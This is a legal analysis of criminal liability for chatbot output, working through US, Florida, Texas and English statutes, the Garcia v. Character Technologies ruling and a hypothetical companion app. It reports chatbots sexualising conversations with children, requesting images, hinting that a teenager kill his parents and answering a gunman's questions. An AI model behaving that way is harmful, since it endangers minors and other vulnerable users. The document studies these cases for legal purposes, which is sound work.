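# Can criminal law reach harmful AI outputs that no human intended?

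## What has to be proved, and why chatbot output makes it hard

The question of criminal liability for AI output is whether a state can prosecute anyone for what a chatbot writes. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a statistical system that has learned how words follow one another from very large amounts of text. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that offers it to users is the deployer, though one company may be both. A chatbot can send sexual messages to a child or answer a gunman's questions about ammunition. According to *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026), the latter happened before a university shooting in Florida, which led the state's attorney general to open a criminal investigation. Quite possibly nobody at the company wanted either output.

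The lack of human intent may not matter much in a lawsuit over damages, since a company can owe money for being careless. But a prosecution can send a person to prison, and courts generally convict only someone who did something forbidden with a blameworthy state of mind.

### The act and the state of mind

Lawyers call the first part of a crime the actus reus, or prohibited act, and it covers more than a physical movement. *Components of Federal Criminal Law*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of killing a federal official, where the prohibited act includes squeezing the trigger, the victim's status as an official, and the death.

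The *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute first produced in 1962 for states revising their criminal laws, defines an act as a bodily movement and requires a voluntary one. A computer makes no bodily movements, so a prosecutor has to point to something a person did, such as approving a training document, choosing a filter setting or launching the product. Failing to act is a weaker basis, because under the Code an omission with no accompanying action counts only if the offence expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act. Federal law, for example, punishes certain professionals who fail to report child abuse. A company that leaves out a safety filter has not committed a crime by that alone, and a prosecutor would do better to describe the conduct as launching without one.

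The second part is the mens rea, or mental element. Offences differ in how much they require, and the possible mental states are usually ranked on a ladder. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the ladder with customers at a rooftop restaurant above a crowd.

| State of mind | Test under the Model Penal Code | The rooftop glass |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to do the act or cause the result | A customer throws a glass at a rival fan, hoping to hit him |
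| Knowledge | The person is practically certain the result will follow | A customer drops a glass, sure it will hit someone, though that is not the goal |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge, aware that it may well fall |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it | A customer leaves a glass on the ledge without a thought for the danger |

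Recklessness and negligence can involve the same glass, ledge and injury, but they differ in whether the customer noticed the danger. Both require a gross departure from how a sensible person would behave. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a jury has to consider why the defendant took it. Under strict liability, which ranks below both, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. It applies only to a limited group of offences, typically involving things like explosives and toxic substances.

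Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so someone who acted on purpose cannot escape a charge of recklessness. Where a statute names no mental element, recklessness is enough under the Code. Federal law has no such uniform rule, and Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* that one has to determine, for each federal crime, which mental state, if any, applies to each element. A single offence may require purpose for the act and something less for a surrounding fact such as the victim's age.

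The Code also defines knowledge differently for results and for existing facts. A person knows that a result will follow only if they are practically certain that it will. For an existing fact, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue. This is the idea behind wilful blindness, where someone avoids confirming what they already think is likely.

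### Timing and proof

The act and the mental element must also coincide. In a 1952 case, the Supreme Court called this the "concurrence of an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". A man who plans to kill his neighbour, drops the plan, and a week later runs the neighbour over by accident has not committed murder.

People make the decisions behind a chatbot before it produces a harmful message, sometimes months before, and no employee is paying attention when the message appears. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that if recklessness is enough for the offence, the relevant choice is the earlier decision to deploy a system whose dangers the company already knows about. This deals with the timing problem well enough, because the person who launches the system has the risk in mind while launching it. But it helps only if launching a system can be the act that the offence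 prohibits. Releasing software to the public does not easily fit a statute that forbids a person to communicate with a child for a sexual purpose.

The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, a standard the US Supreme Court made a constitutional requirement in 1970. A civil claimant normally needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Nobody can observe a state of mind, so juries infer it from what the defendant did, wrote and had been told. For a company, the evidence is mostly emails, test reports and policies.

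### How a chatbot's reply comes about

Several layers shape a reply, and often different people are in charge of each.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. In further training, people or other models score sample replies against a behaviour policy, a company document stating which outputs are acceptable, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour replies that score well. A worked example in that policy can therefore influence conversations its writer never imagined. No engineer writes out the rules the model ends up with, which is why Gervais and Nay describe training as closer to growing a system than building one.

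The deployer adds system instructions, a text that comes before every conversation and sets the bot's character and limits. These are much quicker to change than the model's weights. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found room for improvement in some areas of child safety and largely addressed the problems by updating the system instructions in its own chat app. Anthropic reported that safety instructions also improved how a later model, Mythos 5.1, handled harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The same model can therefore be noticeably safer in one company's app than in another's.

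Filters are separate programs that check a user's message or the model's reply and can block it. Somebody has to choose how strict they are, and a stricter setting catches more harmful exchanges but usually more innocent ones too. The newsletter Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called that model's cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and said they could frustrate users.

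Finally, the output depends on the user's message, or prompt, and on chance. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, a fragment of a word), the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, treats this as one reason why these systems fit poorly with a law made for tools and their operators. Small risks also accumulate over a conversation. If a bot has a 0.64% chance of producing something forbidden in any one reply, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure in twenty replies is 1 − 0.9936²⁰, or about 12%.

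All of this takes seconds. No employee reads the reply before the user does.

A Chinese prosecution shows how the layers can complicate a trial. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that 3,618 of 12,495 sampled chat segments (about 29%) contained content that counted as obscene under Chinese law. On appeal, the defence blamed the foreign models underlying the app and asked for experiments on whether the developers' instructions necessarily led to pornographic output. The appeal court postponed the hearing to get expert evidence, and the case was still undecided in early 2026. Intent was easy to prove, though, because the developers' own system instructions expressly allowed explicit sexual content, and it would be much harder to prove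 against a company whose instructions forbade it.

### Who can be the defendant

The Shanghai court convicted people, and an American court would also need a defendant other than the AI model. Under the Model Penal Code, a "person" who commits an offence is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, which excludes an AI model. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that the responsible parties are the people who design, deploy and use them.

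Some states have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI by statute. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from recognising it and defined personhood to include legal obligations as well as rights, which seems to rule out prosecuting a model as well as protecting one. Idaho passed a similar ban in 2022. Lists of these laws differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota alongside Idaho and Utah, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* later adds Tennessee. North Dakota's inclusion is doubtful because, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Liebman also observes that the Idaho and Utah laws do not affect corporate personhood, so the company behind a model can still be a defendant.

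Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, accepts that a chatbot cannot form a guilty mind but asks why the law should not prosecute the functional equivalent of one when a bot plainly helps with a foreseeable crime. Sheppard concedes that it is hard to say whom to punish and how. A model has no liberty or money to lose, and its operator can run another copy. Gervais and Nay reject the idea because punishment presupposes something that can bear blame. In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) raises the more useful question of whether a person can still be guilty when they hand all or part of the prohibited act to a machine.

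That leaves people and companies. An employee's guilt depends only on that employee's own actions and state of mind. US courts have also been able to convict companies since the early twentieth century, usually punishing them with fines. Separate rules determine whose state of mind counts as the company's.

A defendant of either kind may be a principal, who commits the offence, or an accomplice. An accomplice intentionally helps or encourages someone else to commit it and, under federal law, faces the same punishment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains. The mental element tends to be stricter for accomplices. According to Just Security's guide, they must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and merely knowing about it is not enough.

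If a user plans a robbery with a chatbot's help, the user is the principal, and a prosecutor could at least try to argue that the company was an accomplice. If a chatbot sends sexual messages to a child, the child is the victim and the bot is not a person, so unless an employee committed the crime, there is no other offender for the company to have helped. Without such an offender, the company can be liable only as a principal.

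### The companion-app case

In a hypothetical case, a company trains its own model and runs it in a companion app, where users chat with an artificial friend. One user says she is 13. The bot turns the conversation sexual and asks her for a photograph.

The company's behaviour policy forbids sexual content with minors, but one of its worked examples marks romantic talk with a minor as acceptable. Before launch, the company red-teamed the bot, meaning it deliberately tried to make the bot misbehave. The bot failed in 120 of 1,000 simulated conversations with minors. An available filter would have cut that to 20, but people would have used the app somewhat less. The safety lead asked for a delay. The product head launched without the filter, though nobody wanted the bot to do what it did.

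These facts are realistic. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's chatbot guidelines had called it acceptable to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation; Meta said the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, filings allege that the chief executive approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. An expert witness in that suit cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta appears not to have released the product tested, judging by Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). That difference matters because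 a prosecutor in the invented case would rely on the launch itself.

The test results can support different claims about what the company knew. With a 12% failure rate, the bot would probably get through a given conversation with a child without failing. But if real children resemble the simulated ones, the chance of at least one failure in 50 conversations is 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or 99.8%. The filter lowers that to 64%, but after 1,000 conversations some failure is practically certain even with the filter on. So a prosecutor could say that the product head knew some child would receive sexual messages, while the defence could say that nobody knew this girl would. Which description counts depends on how the offence defines the forbidden result. Recklessness is easier to argue, since 120 failures in 1,000 is a substantial risk on most views, and the dispute would be about whether the lost use justified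 leaving the filter off. Even then, the prosecution must prove that the product head had seen the figures.

Proving knowledge of the girl's age is even harder. She typed her age into the chat and the model used it to generate its reply, but no one at the company had read it when the bot asked for the photograph.

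## Testing the output against solicitation and grooming laws

A bot that makes its conversation with a child sexual behaves much like an online predator, so a prosecutor would probably look first at the offences that legislatures wrote for predators. Many of these offences are called solicitation, a term with two meanings in criminal law.

Solicitation, in its general sense, means asking another person to commit a crime. Chatbots can produce such requests. A letter from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) to AI companies mentions a lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. If he had killed them, the teenager would have been the offender. The Model Penal Code requires the person asking to have the purpose of bringing the crime about, so a company whose chatbot produces such a request by accident is far from guilty of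 solicitation.

In the other sense, soliciting means trying to draw a child into sexual activity, which federal law calls enticement, and the child is the victim. Texas has two offences with similar names. Justia's *Criminal Solicitation of a Minor* (2022) covers asking a minor to do something that would be a serious offence, and Justia's *Online Solicitation of a Minor* (2023) covers sexual messages and requests to meet.

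Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. Some grooming offences require a later act by the adult. Florida, for example, punishes travelling to meet a child after luring them online, which software cannot do. Solicitation offences fit AI output better because a message can be enough to commit one.

### What the statutes require

The federal enticement offence, section 2422(b) in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, carries between ten years and life in prison. Section 2251(a) of the same title sets a minimum of 15 years for persuading a minor into sexually explicit conduct to produce an image of it. Florida has several relevant offences in the Florida Statutes' *Computer pornography; prohibited computer usage; traveling to meet minor; penalties* (2025), and in 2024 it added another, found in the Florida Senate's *Harmful communication to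 a minor* (2025). In England and Wales, section 15A of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in its April 2019 wording, sets a maximum of two years for sexual communication with a child.

| Offence | Who can commit it | What has to happen | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal 2422(b), enticement | "Whoever" | Persuading someone under 18 to engage in criminal sexual activity | Knowledge |
| Federal 2251(a), production | Any person | Persuading a minor into sexually explicit conduct | Purpose of producing an image |
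| Florida 847.0135(3)(a), soliciting | Any person | Using an online service to lure a child into unlawful sexual conduct | Knowledge |
| Florida 847.0135(5)(a), lewd exhibition | A person | A real or simulated sexual act, live online, that a child under 16 sees | Intent for the act, "should know" for the child's age |
| Florida 847.01385, harmful communication | An adult | A pattern of explicit descriptions sent to a minor | Ignorance of the child's age is no defence |
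| Texas 33.021(b), explicit messages | A person aged 17 or over | Sexually explicit communication with a minor | Intent to commit one of a list of sexual offences |
| Texas 33.021(c), meeting | A person | Asking a minor to meet someone | Knowledge, and intent that sexual contact follow |
| England and Wales, section 15A | A person aged 18 or over | Sexual communication with a child under 16 | Purpose of obtaining sexual gratification |

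### Whether a company can be the offender

In all of these legal systems, "person" normally includes a company unless the context suggests otherwise, as does "whoever" in federal law. Section 2251 sets a separate penalty, a fine, for organisations. So neither word alone prevents a prosecutor from charging an AI company with enticement, production or Florida's soliciting offence.

Age limits are a bigger problem, because a legislature that writes an age into an offence almost certainly has human beings in mind. Read literally, the Texas rule would mean that a company could commit the offence only once it had existed for 17 years. Florida's lewd exhibition offence has the same problem, though less obviously. It applies to "a person", but the grade of the felony depends on whether the offender is over or under 18, and there is no grade for a defendant without an age.

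An age limit does not protect employees, who are adults. American companies can be criminally liable for offences their employees commit at work, so a prosecutor might overcome the limit by proving that an employee committed the offence. But the prosecutor would also have to prove every other element against that employee, and nobody at the company sent the child a message.

Federal law partly answers this last point. According to the historical notes in govinfo's edition, the enticement statute does not mention people who cause or procure the offence because section 2 of title 18 already makes them principals. Section 2 covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The usual example is a smuggler who gets an unsuspecting traveller to carry a suitcase of drugs. A prosecutor could argue that the company caused the bot's messages in the same way.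 It is an open question whether a court would accept a language model in place of the traveller. Unlike the smuggler, who knows the suitcase contains drugs, the company may not have known what the bot would write.

### What the bot has to ask for

Sexual talk alone is not enticement. The defendant must persuade the child to engage in sexual activity for which someone could be charged with a crime. When a man sends a girl sexual messages, that activity is usually sex with him, but a bot cannot physically have sex with anyone.

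The Texas meeting offence has the same problem. A companion bot may well suggest meeting up, and under the statute it is no defence that the meeting never took place. But the child has to be meeting a "person", and a fictional character is not one. Someone must also intend sexual contact to follow.

A request for a sexual image avoids this difficulty, because the child can comply alone. Section 2427 of Title 18 counts child pornography offences as sexual activity for the purposes of enticement. Section 2251(a) fits the request even more closely, because it specifically covers persuading a minor to engage in explicit conduct to produce an image. Neither offence requires a meeting or a sexual motive. But the image must show sexually explicit conduct, so asking for an ordinary selfie is not enough, even if the rest of the conversation is sinister.

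The more natural reading of the enticement statute is that its reference to a chargeable person describes a kind of activity, and that the prosecution need not identify anyone who could face trial for it. A defence lawyer might still ask who that person is, if the bot is not a person and nobody at the company wanted the image.

Two of the offences cover talk alone. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a message is sexual if a reasonable person would consider it so, regardless of anyone's purpose, so machine-written text can qualify. The offence also covers encouraging the child to send sexual messages. Florida's harmful-communication offence requires a pattern of explicit and detailed descriptions that is "harmful to minors", a standard related to obscenity. Both offences fit the bot's words best, but they apply only to adult offenders.

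### Knowledge and purpose

The English offence also requires the defendant to communicate "for the purpose of obtaining sexual gratification", which effectively excludes companies. A company operates for revenue and its users' time, and has no sexual desires. An employee might use the bot for sexual gratification, but that would be a personal purpose and hard to attribute to the company. Oddly, a company that deliberately sold sexual chats to 13-year-olds would not commit this offence if it did so purely for money.

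Until 2015, Texas had a broader test, under which it was enough to intend to "arouse or gratify the sexual desire of any person", which would include the user. An app that sells erotic role-play arguably has that aim. The state's highest criminal court struck the provision down in 2013 because it restricted too much lawful speech, and the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344* (2015) replaced it with a test of intent to commit one of a list of sexual offences. The same act deleted a clause that had stopped defendants accused of soliciting a meeting from arguing that they were only engaging in a fantasy, an argument that companies offering fictional companions would want to make.

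Enticement and Florida's soliciting offence require knowledge instead. Under the Florida offence, the defendant must knowingly use an online service to lure a child or someone "believed by the person to be a child". Belief is enough because police officers often pose as children. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2018, in a ruling quoted in the annotations to the Florida Statutes, that such a sting can support a conviction. Stings work because they show what the suspect believed. An investigator posing as a 13-year-old could easily show what a companion bot will write, but not what anyone at the company believed, since nobody there was reading the conversation. The transcript would be more useful as a warning to the company, because if nothing changed, the managers who read it would find it much harder to deny knowing about later conversations.

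For some of the offences, the prosecution has to prove much less about what the defendant knew of the child's age. In England it has to show only that the defendant did not reasonably believe the child was 16 or over, which is true of anyone who never thought about the child at all. US federal courts generally do not require proof that a defendant charged under section 2251(a) knew the minor's age, partly because people who produce sexual images of children deal with the child directly and can check. That reasoning is less convincing for an AI company whose staff never meet its users, although the company could build an age check into the app.

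But section 2251(a) has its own purpose requirement. The defendant must persuade the child for the purpose of producing an image. That purpose has to belong to a person, even if a bot's request for a photograph can seem purposeful, and the people who launched the bot usually meant to attract customers rather than to produce such images.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to use one of these statutes against an AI company was in a civil case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion app, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in 2025.

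At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. According to those allegations, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mostly to bots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Many bots insisted that they were real people. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and his parents eventually confiscated his phone. He found it again five days later and exchanged messages with one of the bots moments before he took his life. The plaintiff also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

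One of Garcia's claims was negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute counts as proof of carelessness. Her complaint referred broadly to laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, but Conway examined Florida's lewd exhibition provision, not its soliciting offence. The defendants argued that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity. Conway pointed to several sexual exchanges, observed that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" about whether these counted as simulation, and let the claim go ahead. Her analysis takes up about a page of a 49-page order. She did not consider who had performed the act, whether anyone had intended it, or whether text in a chat window is a sexual act committed "live".

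This does not show that a prosecutor could prove a crime. Conway drew every reasonable inference in Garcia's favour and asked only whether the claim was plausible, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Florida courts must also read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused, so the uncertainty about simulation, which did not hurt Garcia's claim, would help a defendant at a criminal trial.

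Most of the other claims that survived needed no criminal state of mind. Ordinary negligence required only that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Product liability depended on the app's design, such as the missing age checks. The claim against Google for aiding and abetting did require actual knowledge. Conway found it plausible because Google employees had allegedly researched the dangers of an earlier model that, according to Garcia, Character.AI was based on. But that was knowledge that the product was defective, and a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge that it was soliciting children. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because there was no physical contact and partly because the bots had addressed Sewell and not his mother.

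The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protected the bots' output. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, but in her view they had not explained why text from a language model communicates anyone's ideas. She drew on a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company hands the decision to an AI tool. Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights of its own.

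Prosecutors should be careful with this reasoning. If no human chose the words, the free-speech defence is weaker, but proving that a human intended them is also harder.

No jury heard the case. Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman had suggested that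 interim wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope about how such lawsuits end. The settlement did not resolve that question or the one about simulation.

### The attorneys general's warning

Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*). A few weeks earlier, after Reuters published details of Meta's chatbot guidelines, attorneys general from 44 states and territories had sent a letter to the industry. They wrote that conduct that would be criminal for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine", and that the behaviour of AI assistants "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws".

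They are right that using a machine is no excuse. None of the statutes exempts messages that software writes, and several exist because people use computers to reach children. But comparing the bot to an employee who read the girl's age and typed the same replies adds an adult who knew how old she was and chose to carry on. When a bot writes the replies, the prosecution has no such person, so the company can point to a missing element of the offence and does not need an excuse. Even the employee might escape the English offence by showing that he did it only for his wages.

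The letter does not identify any criminal statute and, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's press release, proposes no specific enforcement action. The letter's closing threat, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," is also narrower than its line about machines. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, one of the attorneys general who led the effort, drew a more useful distinction in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), between an algorithm going astray and the people running a company adopting guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". A prosecutor can investigate the states of mind of people who adopt guidelines, but approving a guideline is not the same act as soliciting a child.

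The states' later actions suggest that they saw the difficulty. By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an investigation that found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who had signed the 2025 letter, proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. He would have less need for new offences if the existing ones clearly worked, though his proposal is hardly an admission that they fail.

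### Charging the companion-app case

In the invented case, the bot turned a conversation with a 13-year-old sexual and asked her for a photograph. The sexual talk alone would be hard to prosecute. The English offence fails because nobody sought gratification, and the Texas one because nobody intended to commit a further offence. Florida's harmful-communication offence is more promising, at least against the product head, because it requires no sexual motive and the product head is an adult who cannot plead ignorance of the girl's age. But the prosecutor would have to convince a court that someone who launches an app "engages in a pattern of communication" with a child they have never heard of. New Hampshire has responded to this kind of problem with an offence written for chatbots.

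The request for a photograph makes the case stronger if the bot asked for a sexual one, because the girl could have complied without anyone else taking part. If she refused, the prosecutor would have to charge an attempt, which generally requires an intention to bring about the crime, and nobody at the company had that intention.

If she sent the image, the test results would matter. The 12% failure rate does not show how often the bot would obtain a picture from a real child. If one failure in ten included a request for a sexual image and one child in twenty complied, the probability of obtaining an image in a single conversation would be 0.12 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.06%. Over 1,000 conversations with minors, the chance of at least one image would be about 45%, and over 10,000 it would be 99.8%. A popular app could reach 10,000 such conversations quickly. So the product head may have been practically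 certain that some child would send an image, but only if the testers had counted image requests separately and the product head had read the figures.

The hardest question in the case is whether this amounts to knowingly persuading a child. The prosecutor would argue that the product head should not need to have been able to name the girl, because the enticement statute protects "any individual" under 18. The defence would answer that persuading is something one person does to another, and that the operator of every large messaging service also knows some child will meet a predator on it. The comparison is imperfect, because a messaging service carries other people's words, while this company's own product wrote the request. Still, a court worried about how far the prosecutor's theory would extend might well prefer the defence's reading.

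On a production charge, the prosecutor would not have to make the argument about the girl's age but would have to prove that someone's purpose was to produce an image. Practical certainty that an image would result would not be enough. Enticement is therefore probably the better charge, even though the production statute, section 2251(a), describes the bot's request more exactly.

The behaviour policy would help a prosecutor less than it first appears. Its worked example shows that somebody approved romantic talk with minors, which can lead to abuse, but that person did not approve sexual talk or requests for photographs. If the example had included a request for a sexual photograph, the prosecutor could have argued that the bot was following the company's instructions.

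## Testing the output against obscenity and child-abuse-image laws

Several of the solicitation charges fail in the companion-app case because nobody at the company wanted anything sexual from the child. Obscenity laws concern the material itself, so a prosecutor does not have to prove a sexual motive, but must show that the material was obscene enough to be illegal and, usually, that somebody knew what it contained.

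### When sexual material loses its protection

American law treats most sexual writing and pictures as protected speech, but obscenity has no protection. The Supreme Court set the current test in *Miller v. California* in 1973. A plain-language version for jurors appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *4.18.1470 Transfer of Obscene Materials to Minors*. The jury must find all of the following:

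- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the material as a whole appeals to a degrading, unhealthy or morbid interest in sex.
- The average person would find that it depicts or describes certain sexual acts in a patently offensive way.
- A reasonable person would find that the material as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Nudity alone does not make material obscene. Jurors should judge by the average adult in the community, not the most prudish or the most tolerant. There is no national standard, so the same chatbot reply could be obscene in one town the company serves and lawful in another.

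The phrase "as a whole" is hard to apply to a chat, because a conversation with a companion bot can run for months without the clear beginning and end of a novel. The prosecutor would want the jury to consider a single exchange, while the defence would want it to consider all 600 messages, most of which are about homework and dragons. Obscenity law developed around books and films, and it doesn't clearly settle which of these the jury should judge.

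The law can restrict more sexual material for minors than for adults. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold a 16-year-old boy pin-up magazines that adults could lawfully buy. New York had banned selling such magazines to anyone under 17 if they were "harmful to minors", which meant that they appealed to a minor's morbid interest in sex, offended adult views of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming importance for minors. Many states now use a version of the Miller test with "for minors" added to each part. Erotic role-play that is legal between a bot and an adult can easily count as harmful to minors under that version if the user is a minor.

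The looser standard in harmful-to-minors laws applies only because the recipient is a minor. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because children might come across it. So a prosecutor using a harmful-to-minors law has to address the recipient's age as well as the content.

### Which laws cover text

Section 1470 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Transfer of obscene material to minors*, 2021) is the closest federal fit for a chatbot that writes to a child. It punishes anyone who knowingly transfers obscene matter to "another individual" whom they know to be under 16. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice the maximum the U.S. Department of Justice gives for selling or distributing obscene material online in general. Prosecutors rarely use section 1470; TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal enforcement, counted 12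 prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 through May (*Transfer of obscene material to minors*).

Nothing in section 1470 limits it to pictures. Section 1465 lists letters and writings among the things that can be obscene, and the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a book without pictures can be obscene. A chat transcript therefore qualifies if it is explicit enough. A company's lawyers might argue that the phrase "another individual" suggests that the sender is also an individual, but the offence begins with "whoever", which normally includes companies.

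Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers only visual depictions, including drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images. The child depicted need not exist. The image must be obscene or, for a narrower group of graphic depictions, lack serious value. Congress passed the law in 2003, a year after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on computer-generated images. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving anime images. According to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the court reasoned that obscene images have no constitutional protection whether the children are real or fictional.

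A bot's text cannot violate section 1466A, however graphic it is. But many companion apps also send pictures of their characters, and an obscene picture of a character who appears to be a minor would fall under the section.

The New York law in *Ginsberg* is a typical state law on supplying harmful material to minors. It covered pictures as well as printed matter with detailed sexual descriptions, but only if the defendant sold it or lent it for money. That would include a paid companion app but arguably not a free one. New York has since added an offence for online communication, which covers words and requires no sale. But the sender must know the communication's content and use it to invite the minor into sexual conduct.

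| Offence | Text | Images | What the defendant must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1470 | Yes, if obscene | Yes, if obscene | The character of the material, and that the recipient is under 16 |
| Section 1466A | No | Yes, including drawn and generated ones | What the image is; no real child is necessary |
| New York law in *Ginsberg* | Yes, if harmful to minors | Yes, if harmful to minors | Reason to know the character of the material and the buyer's age |

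### Knowing what is in text that does not exist yet

The knowledge requirement goes back to the case of a Los Angeles bookseller who was sentenced to jail under a city ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop. The courts applied the ordinance without asking whether he knew what the book contained. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the ordinance had no element of "scienter", the legal term for guilty knowledge. CBLDF's *Obscenity Case Files* (2013), from a group that defends comic-book sellers, quotes the Court's main reason, which was that a bookseller who is liable for books he has not read will stock only the ones he has inspected, and the public will lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

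The Court did not say how much knowledge is enough. It later accepted two cases to settle the question but decided them on other grounds, as Justice Harlan complained in his dissent in *Redrup v. New York*. The Court gave an answer in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). The defendants had argued that the prosecution must prove they knew the material was legally obscene, as MTSU's *Hamling v. United States* recounts. The Court held that it was enough for them to know the contents of what they distributed and its character and nature, whether or not they believed it was obscene. A company therefore cannot defend itself by relying on a legal memo that concluded its bot's erotic writing was not obscene under the Miller test.

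The Ninth Circuit's *20.32 Transfer of Obscene Material to a Minor*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, requires the defendant to have known the content, character and nature of the material "at the time of the transfer". A bookseller can open a book before selling it, but no employee reads a chatbot's reply before the bot sends it. Read literally, the instruction makes a conviction impossible whenever a bot writes something new.

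A prosecutor could argue that a company need only know the kind of thing its bot writes. Suppose a wholesaler ships 1,000 sealed parcels and knows from opening a sample that about 120 contain obscene magazines, but not which ones. It would be strange to acquit him because he never opened the parcel a particular customer received. A company that has tested its bot thoroughly is in much the same position. The Massachusetts instruction supports this argument a little, since it requires knowledge only of the "general contents" of the material.

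The defence would reply that the parcels already had contents when the shipper sent them, and he could have opened them all. It would also say that the argument has no natural limit, because any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will at some point produce something obscene for a child, and its operator knows this. If that knowledge were enough, the operator, like the bookseller in *Smith*, could protect itself only by withdrawing a great deal of lawful speech.

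Courts would probably have to draw a line based on how often the bot produces such text. The operators of an app sold for erotic role-play know that most conversations will be explicit. They know the character of the material about as well as a magazine distributor does, and the only real dispute is about the user's age. If a homework assistant produces such text once in a million conversations, its operators' knowledge looks more like awareness of a risk, which is recklessness, and section 1470 requires more.

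Wilful blindness is another way to prove knowledge. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, a person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This test is hard to apply to the text of a reply, because when the company launches the bot there is no text to avoid reading, and any given conversation will probably go well. The doctrine is more useful after launch, for example against a manager who switches off an alert system because it keeps finding sexual chats.

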